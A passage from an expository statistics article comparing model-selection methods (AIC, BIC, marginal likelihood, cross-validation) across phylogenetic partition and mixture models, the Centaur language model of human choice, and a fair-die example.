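where L is the maximised likelihood, qₖ is the number of parameters used only by block k, nₖ is the number of sites in that block, and q_c is the number of parameters that all blocks share. The change follows from the derivation of BIC, because the width of the likelihood's peak depends on how many sites provide information about a parameter. The larger partition model had 42 parameters, 21 for each block, so its penalty was 42 ln 1,000 = 290 instead of 42 ln 2,000 = 319. The mixture model had 43 parameters, including one for the class weights, and a penalty of 327. The more accurate formula for the partition model therefore increases its advantage over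 the mixture.

The table compares the points at which the preferred model changes in the three simulations.

| Simulation | AIC favours the partition model up to | Mixture model more accurate from | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crotty and Holland, 4 species | 30% of sites misplaced | 5% | Correct tree |
| Crotty and Holland, 12 species | 24% | 2% | Edge lengths |
| Liu and colleagues, 8 species | 25% | 15% | Edge lengths |

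Liu and colleagues also simulated trees with very short edges, along which they expected only one to five substitutions per block. On these trees, partition models estimated the edge lengths better than mixture models did. AIC was also less reliable, with average errors of 14 to 102 points depending on the model, compared with 11 to 21 points for the longer edges. The usual parameter count no longer measures overfitting correctly when an edge length is close to zero, its lowest possible value.

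### A marginal AIC

*Comparing partition and mixture models with Akaike information criteria* (2026), by Susko and colleagues, attributes the problem to the difference between conditional and marginal probabilities, which makes the two models' AIC values incomparable. They explore three corrections. They simulate data on the same four-species trees as Crotty and Holland's first experiment, with 100 data sets at each level of misplacement from 0% (the correct partition) to 50% (where the two blocks have the same mix of sites).

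One correction is the marginal AIC (mAIC), which uses a marginal likelihood for both models. A direct way to calculate this for a partition model is to keep its fitted classes, ignore the labels, and average the likelihood at each site over all the classes, weighting each class by its block's share of the alignment. In the earlier example, the partition model would then score ln 0.025 = −3.69 per site, the same as the mixture model, and the lead of 470 nats would disappear.

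This calculation gives the mixture model an advantage if both models have the same kinds of classes. The mixture model's parameters maximise the averaged likelihood, while the partition model's maximise the conditional likelihood, so the partition model's averaged score can equal the mixture model's but never exceed it. With two classes, the partition model's only advantage is the one-nat penalty on the mixture model's extra weight parameter. A win for the mixture model is then weak evidence, but the size of the gap suggests how well the blocks separate the different kinds of site, with a small gap suggesting that they mostly do.

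In practice the two models often have different classes. For example, an analyst may compare a partition with one block per gene to a mixture of typical amino-acid frequencies, and then neither model is guaranteed to do better. In *A New Information Theoretic Approach Shows that Mixture Models Outperform Partitioned Models*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues applied mAIC and several other methods to a diverse collection of real data sets. Mixture models did better on all the amino-acid data sets. The result shows that ordinary AIC's preference for partitions can depend on the labels. Whether mixture models find better trees can't be tested directly on real data, because the true trees are unknown.

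Giacomelli, Pisani and colleagues (2026), in *Phylogenomic mixture models outperform homogeneous and partitioned models*, compared the accuracy of the three types of model on simulated protein data. When amino-acid frequencies varied between sites, the mixture models fitted best and were the most accurate. CAT-GTR, a mixture model with no fixed number of classes, performed best. It also did well when the frequencies didn't vary, because it then reduced to a single class. Partition models often produced false trees when long-branch attraction was present, and Giacomelli and colleagues advise strongly against using them for a study's main result.

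According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier simulation study by Whelan and Halanych instead found that CAT mixture models performed worse than partition models and took longer to run. Simulation results depend on how researchers generate the data. Variation between individual sites favours mixture models, while variation only between genes favours partition models with the right boundaries. The newer results are good evidence for mixture models if real proteins vary from site to site, which Giacomelli and colleagues say they always seem to do.

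### What to hold out

Cross-validation is already common for choosing among mixture models. Lartillot (2023), in *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, compared it with Bayes factors and WAIC, using mathematical results, simulations and real data. Bayes factors selected complex models too rarely. Lartillot recommends leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC, which an analyst can calculate together from one run of the usual Bayesian software. Lartillot also found that the existing k-fold calculation in PhyloBayes, a program for fitting these models, was numerically inaccurate.

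Lartillot also argues that prediction matters even if no new sites will ever appear. A model can predict new data well only by capturing real features of the process, so its predictive score should indicate how accurate its estimates are. Crotty and Holland's simulations are a counterexample. With 10% to 30% of the sites in the wrong block, the labels were still informative enough to give the partition model the better AIC, even though its tree was wrong.

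The standard procedure holds out random columns. *Bayesian Cross-Validation Comparison of Amino Acid Replacement Models* ran five rounds of cross-validation, each holding out a new random fifth of the columns. On most data sets, mixture models did better than models with a single set of substitution rates for all sites. *Ant backbone phylogeny resolved by modelling compositional heterogeneity among sites* used leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC to compare CAT-GTR with smaller mixtures and a single-class model. These comparisons avoid the problem with labels because none of the models uses labels.

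Holding out random columns doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst knows which gene each held-out column came from and the partition model can still use that label. On 1,000 held-out sites like those in the earlier example, the partition model would again lead by 470 nats. Liu and colleagues warn that cross-validation may have the same limitations as AIC here.

The analyst could hide the gene labels of the held-out columns, so that both models average over their classes. This tests how well the models predict a random site whose gene is unknown. Alternatively, the analyst could give both models the labels by letting the mixture model's weights differ between genes. Liu and colleagues write both models as special cases of a general form in which each site has its own class weights. A mixture model uses the same weights at every site, and a partition model gives each site a weight of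 1 for one class and 0 for the others. Weights that vary by gene lie between these extremes, so the analyst can estimate from the data how far each gene's sites belong to one class.

Holding out whole genes would test the partition model's main assumption, that the sites in a gene evolve alike. The partition model has no label for a new gene, but it can average over the classes once for the whole gene:

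ln Σₖ wₖ Πᵢ p(sᵢ | θₖ).

Suppose a new gene has 1,000 sites, all from one class, with the same probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 as before. The partition model scores 1,000 ln 0.04 − ln 2 = −3,219.6, where the ln 2 term, about 0.7 nats, is the whole penalty for not knowing the gene's class. The mixture model averages over the classes separately at every site and scores −3,688.9, which is 469 nats lower. If half of the gene's sites come from each class instead, the partition model scores −3,912.0, which is 223 nats below the mixture model.

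Averaging site by site, as in the marginal calculation above, therefore removes both the advantage of knowing the labels and the partition model's assumption that neighbouring sites share a class, which may be true. Whether to average by site or by gene depends on what the analyst wants to predict, and the two methods can favour different models.

The labels must also not depend on the held-out data. Some methods group sites by evolutionary rates estimated from the same columns that the model will then predict. In the example with two classes, assigning each site to whichever class gave it the higher probability would guarantee a lead of 470 nats per 1,000 sites, even if the sites in each class had nothing else in common. This is circular validation, because the data being predicted determined the labels. PartitionFinder's choice of which genes to merge is easier to test fairly, because an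 analyst can repeat it using only the training columns.

### How far the repair goes

The marginal AIC corrects a specific mismatch, but a similar one can occur with other models. In the roach data, for example, the varying-intercept model's false advantage almost disappeared once Vehtari averaged over the possible intercepts. Because the marginal AIC was designed for partition models, an analyst comparing other models can't use it to determine which quantities to average over.

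AIC and BIC also have some problems when all the models compared are evolutionary models. AIC's penalty assumes that the parameters maximise the likelihood being scored, but a partition model's parameters don't do this once the analyst averages over its classes. Lartillot describes a generalised information criterion whose penalty allows for other methods of estimation. Susko and Roger found that very short edges and small mixture weights bias AIC, and that cross-validation with a bias correction estimated the expected predictive score better than AIC did. BIC has difficulty with mixtures that have more classes than they need.

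Even a perfect estimate of the predictive score may not identify the best tree. Susko and Roger give cases in which the expected predictive score favours an incorrect model. If the two models produce different trees, as Crotty and Holland's did, the analyst can simulate data from each fitted model and check how often the other model recovers the tree used in the simulation. These simulations show whether one model's errors could explain the disagreement, which a difference in mAIC or held-out score can't show by itself.

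## Language models against psychological theories of choice

Biologists can count the parameters of partition and mixture models by similar rules, but no parameter count gives a sensible penalty for a large language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and compared it with established psychological models, mainly by held-out log-likelihood.

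Binz and colleagues built their model, Centaur, from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters. A language model gives probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) based on the text before it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama (trained it further) on a data set called Psych-101, which contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. They wrote out each participant's session as text, with the instructions, what the participant saw, each key press and its result. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

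The rivals were 14 cognitive and statistical models, each suited to particular tasks. One is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which applies to experiments where people choose repeatedly between slot machines. It gives each machine an estimated value, V, and after a reward r it updates the value of the chosen machine:

V ← V + α(r − V).

This is the same formula as simple exponential smoothing. The probability of choosing a machine is proportional to e^(βV), so people choose the higher-valued machine more consistently when β is larger.

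### Scores on new participants and new experiments

Binz and colleagues fitted all the models to 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested them on the other 10%. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a familiar task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, and no experiment in Psych-101 has exactly three. The table gives the average loss per response, which is the negative log-likelihood in nats, so lower is better.

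| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, Centaur's loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the response a person gave, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur's lead over them was 0.13 nats before rounding, and it scored better in all but one experiment. Binz and colleagues report a t statistic of 128 for this lead, but their test treats all 992,867 responses as independent. If each of the roughly 6,000 test participants counted as a single observation, the statistic would be about 10, which still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

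Binz and colleagues also fitted one set of parameters for each cognitive model to all the training participants together. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this disadvantages traditional models, because psychologists usually fit them to each person and test them on that person's other choices. Centaur's prompt contains the participant's earlier choices, so its predictions can adapt to the individual. The values in the Rescorla–Wagner model also change during a session, but its parameters α and β stay the same for everyone.

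If half of the participants press the left key 90% of the time and the other half press it 10% of the time, a model with one fixed probability for everyone has a loss of 0.693 nats per choice. A predictor that infers each person's group from their first few choices will soon approach a loss of 0.325. Its lead of 0.37 nats is almost three times Centaur's, although it contains no theory of why people prefer either key. An analyst could make the comparison fairer by giving each cognitive model a distribution of parameter values across people and updating it after every choice.

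Binz and colleagues have some evidence of how much Centaur gains from earlier choices. In two experiments, they also had Centaur predict each response independently of the others, and it then only matched the cognitive models.

In the three-machine task, the cognitive model was barely better than guessing evenly among the machines, which gives a loss of 1.10. But its parameters came from an experiment with two machines, and its loss may be high because those values don't carry over. A psychologist would normally refit them to the new task.

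A model that predicts new participants well may not predict new experiments well. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on Psych-101. For new participants, all 14 beat the best model without fine-tuning, which had a loss of 0.647. On 18 new experiments, only three beat that model, which had a loss of 0.869. The eight models that Oh and Gobet consider most comparable had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 for new participants, but between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new experiments. A researcher who wants to use such a model for a new kind of experiment therefore needs to hold out whole experiments when testing it.

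### Why counting parameters fails

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, so with 10.7 million choices its BIC penalty of (k/2) ln n is about 5.7 × 10¹¹ nats. A loss of half a nat per choice totals about 5.3 million nats. The penalty is more than 100,000 times as large, so Centaur would lose a BIC comparison even if it predicted every choice perfectly.

Most of those parameters were not fitted to Psych-101, however. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a small addition to each layer, called a low-rank adapter. If a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

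XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α is now a fixed scaling factor. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, so the adapter has a rank of 8. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has 67 million weights, but its adapter has only 131,072. In total, the adapters add 0.15% to the size of Llama, or about 105 million parameters.

Counting only these parameters reduces the BIC penalty to about 850 million nats, which is still 160 times the total loss. The AIC penalty would be 105 million nats, which implies a loss per choice about 10 nats higher on new data than on the training data. The loss for new participants was 0.44 nats per choice, and the training loss can't be below zero, so the difference was at most 0.44. The effective number of parameters in AIC's sense must therefore be less than about 5 million, under 5% of the number Binz and colleagues trained.

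The assumptions behind the criteria fail too. Doubling every number in L₁ and halving every number in L₂ leaves the predictions unchanged, so the likelihood lacks the isolated peak that BIC's derivation requires. Mixtures with too many components have the same problem. The fitted parameters also don't maximise the likelihood, because Binz and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data, having found that longer training caused overfitting. An analyst can't calculate WAIC either, because fine-tuning produces a single set of weights rather than a posterior.

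Oh and Gobet's results show how arbitrary it is to choose which parameters to count. They fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters using adapters of rank 64, and one with 14 billion parameters using adapters of rank 4. Their losses for new participants were almost the same, 0.513 and 0.516. Counting all the parameters could therefore penalise the larger model more than the smaller one, while counting only the trained parameters could penalise it less.

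In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur has 7,000 times as many parameters as data points. They put the ratio at 14 million when both are measured in bits, but their own figures of 16 bits per parameter and at most 5 bits per choice imply about 22,000. Either ratio would be a good reason to distrust Centaur's fit to its training data, but neither explains its lower loss for new participants.

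Binz and colleagues report an AIC of 72.5 for Centaur in one analysis, in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. The log-likelihood of discrete choices can't be above zero, so they counted at most 36 parameters for Centaur, and probably none. Counting none is defensible, because all the participants in this analysis came from the test set and Centaur had not been fitted to them.

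A simple psychological model with an AIC of 71.7 matched Centaur in that analysis. Binz and colleagues designed it after examining the ten responses on which Centaur most outperformed an earlier model, then scored the new model on data that included those responses. This is a mild form of circular validation, and AIC's penalty for the model's fitted parameters doesn't correct for it.

### Marginal likelihood in neural networks

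The marginal likelihood averages over parameter values instead of counting parameters. Researchers had already used the Laplace approximation to it to choose between neural network designs when *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) questioned its use for this purpose. The paper argues that the marginal likelihood measures how likely a model was to produce the data before training, whereas people choosing a network usually want to know how well it will predict after training. Lotfi and colleagues found that the marginal likelihood and predictive performance after training can even be negatively correlated across network designs.

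As with the fitted coin, poor early forecasts lower a model's marginal likelihood even if it soon learns to predict well. As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first m predictions:

ln p(yₘ₊₁, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ) = Σᵢ₌ₘ₊₁ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose 12 of the 60 heads in the earlier 100-toss example came in the first 20 tosses. With a uniform prior, the fitted coin's log marginal likelihood over all 100 tosses is 0.091 nats below the fair coin's. The fitted coin is 0.925 nats behind on the first 20 tosses but 0.834 nats ahead on the remaining 80.

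Lotfi and colleagues still consider the marginal likelihood suitable for comparing fixed hypotheses. They say it often works better than cross-validation for setting the parameters of Gaussian processes, a family of models for unknown functions. It can also tune many settings at once from the training data, which would be impractical with cross-validation.

Even the conditional version would require a prior and a posterior over Centaur's huge number of weights. But Centaur's score for a single held-out participant has the same form as a log marginal likelihood, because it adds up the log probability of each choice given the earlier ones. Poor predictions early in a session therefore count against Centaur too.

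### How much Centaur relies on earlier choices

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when given no psychological task. On other tasks, it did worse than the cognitive models without the choice history.

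Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had performed best. Centaur still scored better than the cognitive models on all four when they removed the instructions, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. With only the sequence of key presses left, it scored better on two of the four. Centaur performed best with the original text, but Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

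The false instruction is weak evidence for that conclusion. The rest of the prompt describes a participant who often pressed other keys, so an accurate predictor should ignore an order to answer "J". The other results are more informative, but they don't make the held-out score wrong. If people tend to repeat their last choice, new participants will do the same, and a model that uses this habit will predict their choices better. Whether using the habit counts as a shortcut depends on whether the researcher wants to predict choices or learn how people respond to the task.

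In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks shift the burden of proof but don't refute the wider research programme. Centaur's creators had not replied to Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments with eight of their own models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained when they removed information:

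R = (ln k − altered loss)/(ln k − original loss).

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly among them. R is 1 if the model's loss is zero and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| Information left in the prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, choices and generic descriptions | −0.12 |
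| Minimal instructions and choices only | −0.26 |

Oh and Gobet found, as Liu and Ding had, that removing the instructions had little effect. But replacing what participants saw and the results of their choices with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" made the models worse than guessing. Xie and Zhu's finding held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

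This is good evidence that Oh and Gobet's models use what happens in the experiment, but weaker evidence of how much information the choice history contains. The models were trained on complete prompts, so their predictions may have worsened partly because the text was unfamiliar. A model trained only on choice histories could learn to give the options equal probability when the history didn't help, so it should rarely do much worse than chance. Retraining on choice histories alone would better test how well earlier choices predict later ones.

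### Test material in the training data

A held-out score is valid only if the predictor has not had prior access to the answers. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, because developers train it on vast amounts of text before anyone chooses the test. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data include test material. Psych-101 comes from publicly available experimental data, so Llama's training data might include some of the results.

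Binz and colleagues checked for contamination with a method called LogProber. If a model has memorised a passage, the rest becomes easy to predict after the first few words. LogProber fits a curve to the cumulative log-likelihood to detect this sudden improvement. They found no sign of contamination in any type of experiment in Psych-101. But they had written the prompts themselves, so a model could have learned an experiment's results from a published article without having memorised the wording of the prompt.

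Contamination would have to be extensive to explain the whole lead. A model that otherwise matched the cognitive models' loss of 0.56 would need to have memorised about 23% of the test responses, and to predict them with certainty, to gain 0.13 nats on average. The same material would also have been in Llama's training data before fine-tuning, yet Llama's loss was slightly higher than that of the cognitive models. Fine-tuning might make memorised answers easier to use, but most of the improvement more likely came from learning from the other participants.

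Binz and colleagues put the test set in a repository with restricted access, which reduces the risk that later models will be trained on it. A stronger safeguard is to test on experiments run after the developer collected the language model's training data.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers often report a language model's average loss per token as its perplexity, which is e raised to that loss. A model that always gave equal probability to 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. But different models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average.

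Suppose two models each give a 1,000-byte passage a log-likelihood of −700 nats. One splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250. Their losses per token are 3.5 and 2.8 nats, so their perplexities are 33 and 16, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits, gives both models 1.01 bits per byte. Like the correction for densities on different scales, this puts both scores in the same unit. Both models must still predict the same text with the same amount of preceding text.

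Binz and colleagues avoided the problem by summing the log-likelihoods of all the tokens in a response and then averaging over responses. The amount of preceding text is harder to equalise. Because of limits on prompt length, Oh and Gobet lost 2.5% of the trials for some models and 25% or 39.6% for others, so they focused on the eight models with the same limit.

Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. Making a model's probabilities more even would raise its perplexity without changing which answer gets the highest probability. Bits per byte would not prevent this, because it corrects only for differences in how models split text.

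### When a better score doesn't mean a better model

The log score can rank predictors differently from other measures, such as accuracy. Suppose one predictor always gives a probability of 0.51 to the option a person then chooses. It picks the right option every time, but its average log loss is 0.673. A second predictor gives the chosen option a probability of 0.95 nine times out of ten and 0.05 the other time. It picks the right option only 90% of the time, but its average log loss is lower, at 0.346, because it is usually both confident and right. Someone who only needs the most likely choice would still do better with the first.

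In *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) give examples where a higher held-out log-likelihood comes with a larger root mean squared error. They also show that this score can favour a worse estimate of a model's parameters. In one example, they simulated 100 points from a line with a slope of 1 and noise that increased along it, then fitted a line that assumed constant noise. The exact posterior's 95% interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07. They compared this posterior with approximations that were deliberately too wide, and the best score on 10,000 new points came from one with an interval of −0.29 to 1.99. Its extra uncertainty about the slope made up for noise that the model had left out. Because this interval includes zero, an analyst who chose the approximation for its score would no longer be confident that the slope was positive.

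Good predictions also don't guarantee realistic simulations. Suppose a slot machine stops paying out after 50 plays, and a participant switches to the other machine a few plays later. A model that always assigns 99% probability to repeating the last choice predicts this participant well, with an average loss of 0.06 nats over 100 plays. But when the model generates its own choices, it switches at random about once every 100 plays, whether or not the machine is still paying out.

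Namazova and colleagues found a similar gap in Centaur. In their task, two machines paid out 80% and 20% of the time, and these probabilities swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices generated by a Rescorla–Wagner model better than Llama did, but when it generated its own choices, it adapted to the swap less well, and in some runs never adapted. Because the choices it predicted didn't come from people, this comparison doesn't directly measure how human Centaur's behaviour is.

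The evidence from human data is mixed. In the horizon task, people explore the less familiar machine more when they have more plays left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model, but its own choices didn't show this effect. In an earlier simulation of the same task, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different features of behaviour, so both results could be right. Namazova and colleagues also found that a specialised model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur on a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's training data.

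Many critics object mainly to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind, rather than to its scores. Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation, and that Centaur behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. Orr and colleagues say Centaur could probably fit almost any data with statistical regularities, including behaviour that no human shows. An established theory of memory, by contrast, rules out memories that become easier to recall over time.

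Oh and Gobet accept that their models don't explain how people choose. They propose using the models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see where a theory could improve. In the study of product ratings, for example, Centaur's better predictions revealed that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings, a pattern the earlier model had missed. Oh and Gobet consider such estimates trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

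## A die that may be fair: when BIC answers better than cross-validation

Centaur's critics objected that a model can predict people's choices well without explaining them. The difference between predicting and explaining is easier to measure with a die. In the blog post *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison*, John Wentworth simulated rolls of a 100-sided die and compared two models. The fair model gives every face a probability of 1/100. The frequency model estimates each face's probability from the rolls, so it has 99 free parameters, since the probabilities must sum to 1.

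Wentworth simulated up to 10,000 rolls of a fair 100-sided die and of a biased one, in which half of the faces had a probability of 1/200 and the other half 3/200. The post compares the models by leave-one-out cross-validation and by marginal likelihood, with a uniform prior over sets of face probabilities. Both methods favoured the right model for each die. But when the die was fair, the marginal likelihood increasingly favoured the fair model as the rolls accumulated, while the cross-validation score stayed flat.

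Wentworth explains that the two methods measure different things. After many rolls of a fair die, the frequency model predicts future rolls as the fair model does, so cross-validation scores them equally. The marginal likelihood also counts the frequency model's poor early predictions. Lotfi and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. It matters for a die because the models also have different implications for the die itself. The fair model implies that the die is symmetrical, which someone could check with calipers.

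### How large the two leads are

If the die is fair, the frequency model's 99 extra parameters raise its best-fit log-likelihood above the fair model's by about half a nat each, or 49.5 nats in total. At 10,000 rolls, BIC subtracts (99/2) ln 10,000 = 456 nats for those parameters, which leaves the fair model 406 nats ahead. AIC subtracts only 99, so the fair model leads by 49.5 nats, give or take a standard deviation of 7, however many rolls there are. Stone proved in 1977 that leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC in large samples, so the fair model's lead under cross-validation should settle at the same level.

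The cross-validation score is therefore flat, as the post says, but it does not have "roughly zero mean", because the lead approaches zero only when divided by the number of rolls. On the biased die, the frequency model gains about 0.13 nats per roll and ends about 1,260 nats ahead, so a lead of 50 nats could easily look like zero on the same chart.

The table gives the fair model's expected lead in nats when the die is fair.

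| Rolls | BIC | Marginal likelihood, uniform prior | Leave-one-out, large-sample value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 292 | 78 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 406 | 187 | 49.5 |
| 100,000 | 520 | 301 | 49.5 |

BIC and the exact marginal likelihood grow at the same rate, but BIC is too high by about 220 nats because it drops the terms that don't grow with n, which are large with 99 parameters. On a fair die the error does no harm. On the biased die after 1,000 rolls, the marginal likelihood favours the frequency model by about 45 nats and AIC favours it by about 82, but BIC favours the fair model by about 160. BIC doesn't switch to the right model until about 2,600 rolls. The example therefore supports Bayesian comparison more than it supports BIC.

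Leave-one-out also has a small-sample problem in this example, because Wentworth used maximum-likelihood estimates. If a face has come up exactly once, leaving out that roll gives the face an estimated probability of zero, so the roll's log score is minus infinity. This would probably happen at least once in 1,000 rolls of the biased die. Adding one to every count, as the uniform prior does, prevents it.

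### Marginal likelihood as cross-validation of every size

Fong and Holmes prove that the two methods are more closely related than they appear. In leave-p-out cross-validation, the analyst holds out every possible set of p observations in turn and averages the log score per held-out observation. Adding these averages for every p from 1 to n gives exactly the log marginal likelihood:

ln p(y) = Σₚ S(p),

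where S(p) is the leave-p-out average. Take a coin with a uniform prior that lands heads twice. Leaving out one toss gives the other head a probability of 2/3, so S(1) = ln(2/3). Leaving out both gives each head a probability of 1/2, so S(2) = ln(1/2). The sum is ln(1/3), which is the log marginal likelihood of two heads.

When the die is fair, the frequency model's forecast of the next roll after m rolls is expected to score about 49.5/m nats worse than the fair model's. Leave-one-out uses only the gap at the end, 49.5/n, and counts it n times, which gives 49.5 for any n. The marginal likelihood adds up the gaps from all the rolls, so the fair model's lead grows like 49.5 ln n. The exact total is lower than BIC's because the uniform prior starts the frequency model with equal probabilities, so its first forecasts are nearly as good as the fair model's.

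A test of whether a die is fair should reward a model for specifying the right probabilities before the first roll. This is a reason to use validation sets as large as the whole data set, even though *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls this a bit odd because it leaves the model no data to learn from.

### One unnecessary parameter

Leave-one-out would almost never choose the wrong model for Wentworth's fair die. The correct model leads by seven standard deviations, and chance would reverse a lead that large less than once in ten million experiments. Leave-one-out is more likely to choose the wrong model when the larger model has only a few extra parameters.

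Suppose someone suspects that one particular face is loaded. The alternative model gives that face its own probability and divides the rest equally among the other 99, so it has one parameter. AIC selects it if it improves the fit by more than 1 nat. When the die is fair, AIC wrongly selects it about 16% of the time at any large sample size, and leave-one-out does so about as often. BIC requires an improvement of ½ ln n, so its error rate falls from 3% at 100 rolls to 0.2% at 10,000 and 0.02% at a million.

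AIC's mistake does little harm to prediction. When AIC wrongly selects the loaded-face model after 10,000 rolls, that model should score only about 1.8 nats worse in total on the next 10,000 than the fair-die model. But someone who used AIC to test dice for fairness would wrongly reject about one fair die in six, and more rolls wouldn't lower that rate.

BIC more often makes the opposite mistake of treating a loaded die as fair. If the suspect face has a probability of 1.25% instead of 1%, then after 10,000 rolls AIC selects the loaded-face model about 83% of the time and BIC only about 28%. Treating this die as fair raises the log loss on the next 10,000 rolls by 2.9 nats, whereas estimating the extra parameter raises it by about half a nat.

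### Consistency and predictive efficiency

Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018) define two properties of model selection methods in *Model Selection Techniques*. A method is consistent if the probability that it selects the best model approaches 1 as the data grow. It is asymptotically efficient if the model it selects eventually predicts as well as the best candidate, even if it isn't the same one. More precisely, the ratio of their expected losses, measured above the loss of the true process, approaches 1. BIC is consistent when a candidate of fixed size is true, while AIC is asymptotically efficient when no candidate is true.

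Which virtue matters more depends partly on whether the true process is among the candidates (M-closed). Simpson (2018), in *I am the supercargo*, divides the cases where it isn't into M-complete, where someone could write down the true process, and M-open, where nobody can.

The die example is unusually close to M-closed. The frequency model allows every possible set of face probabilities, so it includes the true process if the rolls are independent and the die doesn't wear. Choosing between the models by marginal likelihood therefore avoids the circularity of counting groups with normal curves.

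Ding and colleagues show that the model that predicts best can differ from the true one. They simulated time series and fitted autoregressive models that used up to 15 previous values. When the true process used 10 previous values, a smaller model predicted best with 100 or 500 observations, because estimating all 10 coefficients added too much error, but the true model predicted best with 2,000 or more. When the true process was a moving average, which no autoregressive model of finite size matches exactly, the best size kept increasing with the data. Consistency has little meaning here because there is no fixed model to find.

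Cross-validation can be made consistent by training on much less of the data. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, describe two results by Shao for linear regression. In 1993 Shao proved that leave-one-out eventually includes every variable that matters, but that its probability of including unnecessary ones doesn't fall to zero. In 1997 Shao showed that training on nₜ of n observations, and averaging over the possible splits, acts in large samples like a penalty per parameter of

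1 + n/nₜ

on the −2 scale. Leave-one-out gives a penalty of 2, the same as AIC. Training on half the data gives 3, which reduces the error rate for one unnecessary parameter from 16% to 8%. To match BIC's penalty of 9.2 at n = 10,000, the analyst would have to train on only about 1,200 observations and test on the other 8,800. At a million observations, the training share would have to fall to about 8%.

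Yang proved in 2005 that no selection method for regression can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. A method is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case error shrinks as fast as any method's can. AIC has this property in a range of regression problems.

One extra parameter is enough to show why the conflict arises. To stop selecting unnecessary parameters, a method must require an improvement in fit that grows without limit as the data accumulate, so it will often leave out a real effect just below that threshold. With BIC, leaving out such an effect loses about ½ ln n nats on n new observations, or 4.6 nats at n = 10,000 and 13.8 at a trillion, while estimating it would lose only half a nat. For any one biased die, BIC eventually detects the bias and the loss disappears, but at every sample size some other die has a bias just too small for BIC to detect.

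Yang's theorem is narrower than its usual summary, that no method can combine the strengths of AIC and BIC. Ding and colleagues describe a bridge criterion, developed for autoregressions in *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015), that performs like BIC when a candidate is true and like AIC when none is. *Asymptotic optimality of a cross-validatory predictive approach to linear model selection* (Chakrabarti and Samanta, 2008) proves that a Bayesian form of cross-validation, in which the training share shrinks as the sample grows, is consistent when a linear model is true and asymptotically optimal for prediction whether or not one is. When no candidate is true, the proof requires even the best candidate's error to be large compared with the penalty, which excludes the borderline effects that cause the conflict in Yang's theorem. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) proposes a method that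 switches between models as data arrive. Its result is compatible with Yang's theorem partly because it adds up the prediction error over all sample sizes so far, instead of measuring it at one.

### The dispute over leave-one-out

The inconsistency of leave-one-out matters to psychologists because they often want to know whether an effect is exactly zero. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, illustrate this inconsistency with data that fit a simple law perfectly.

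Their first example is a law such as "all swans are white", which gives a white swan a probability of 1. The rival model treats that probability as unknown, with a uniform prior. After n white swans, the rival predicts each left-out swan with probability n/(n + 1), so its total log score is n ln(n/(n + 1)), which approaches −1. The law scores 0, so its lead stays below 1 nat. If the analyst converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, the law's weight stays below 0.731. The rival's marginal likelihood is 1/(n + 1) and the law's is 1, so after 10,000 white swans the ratio is 10,001 to 1 in favour of the law.

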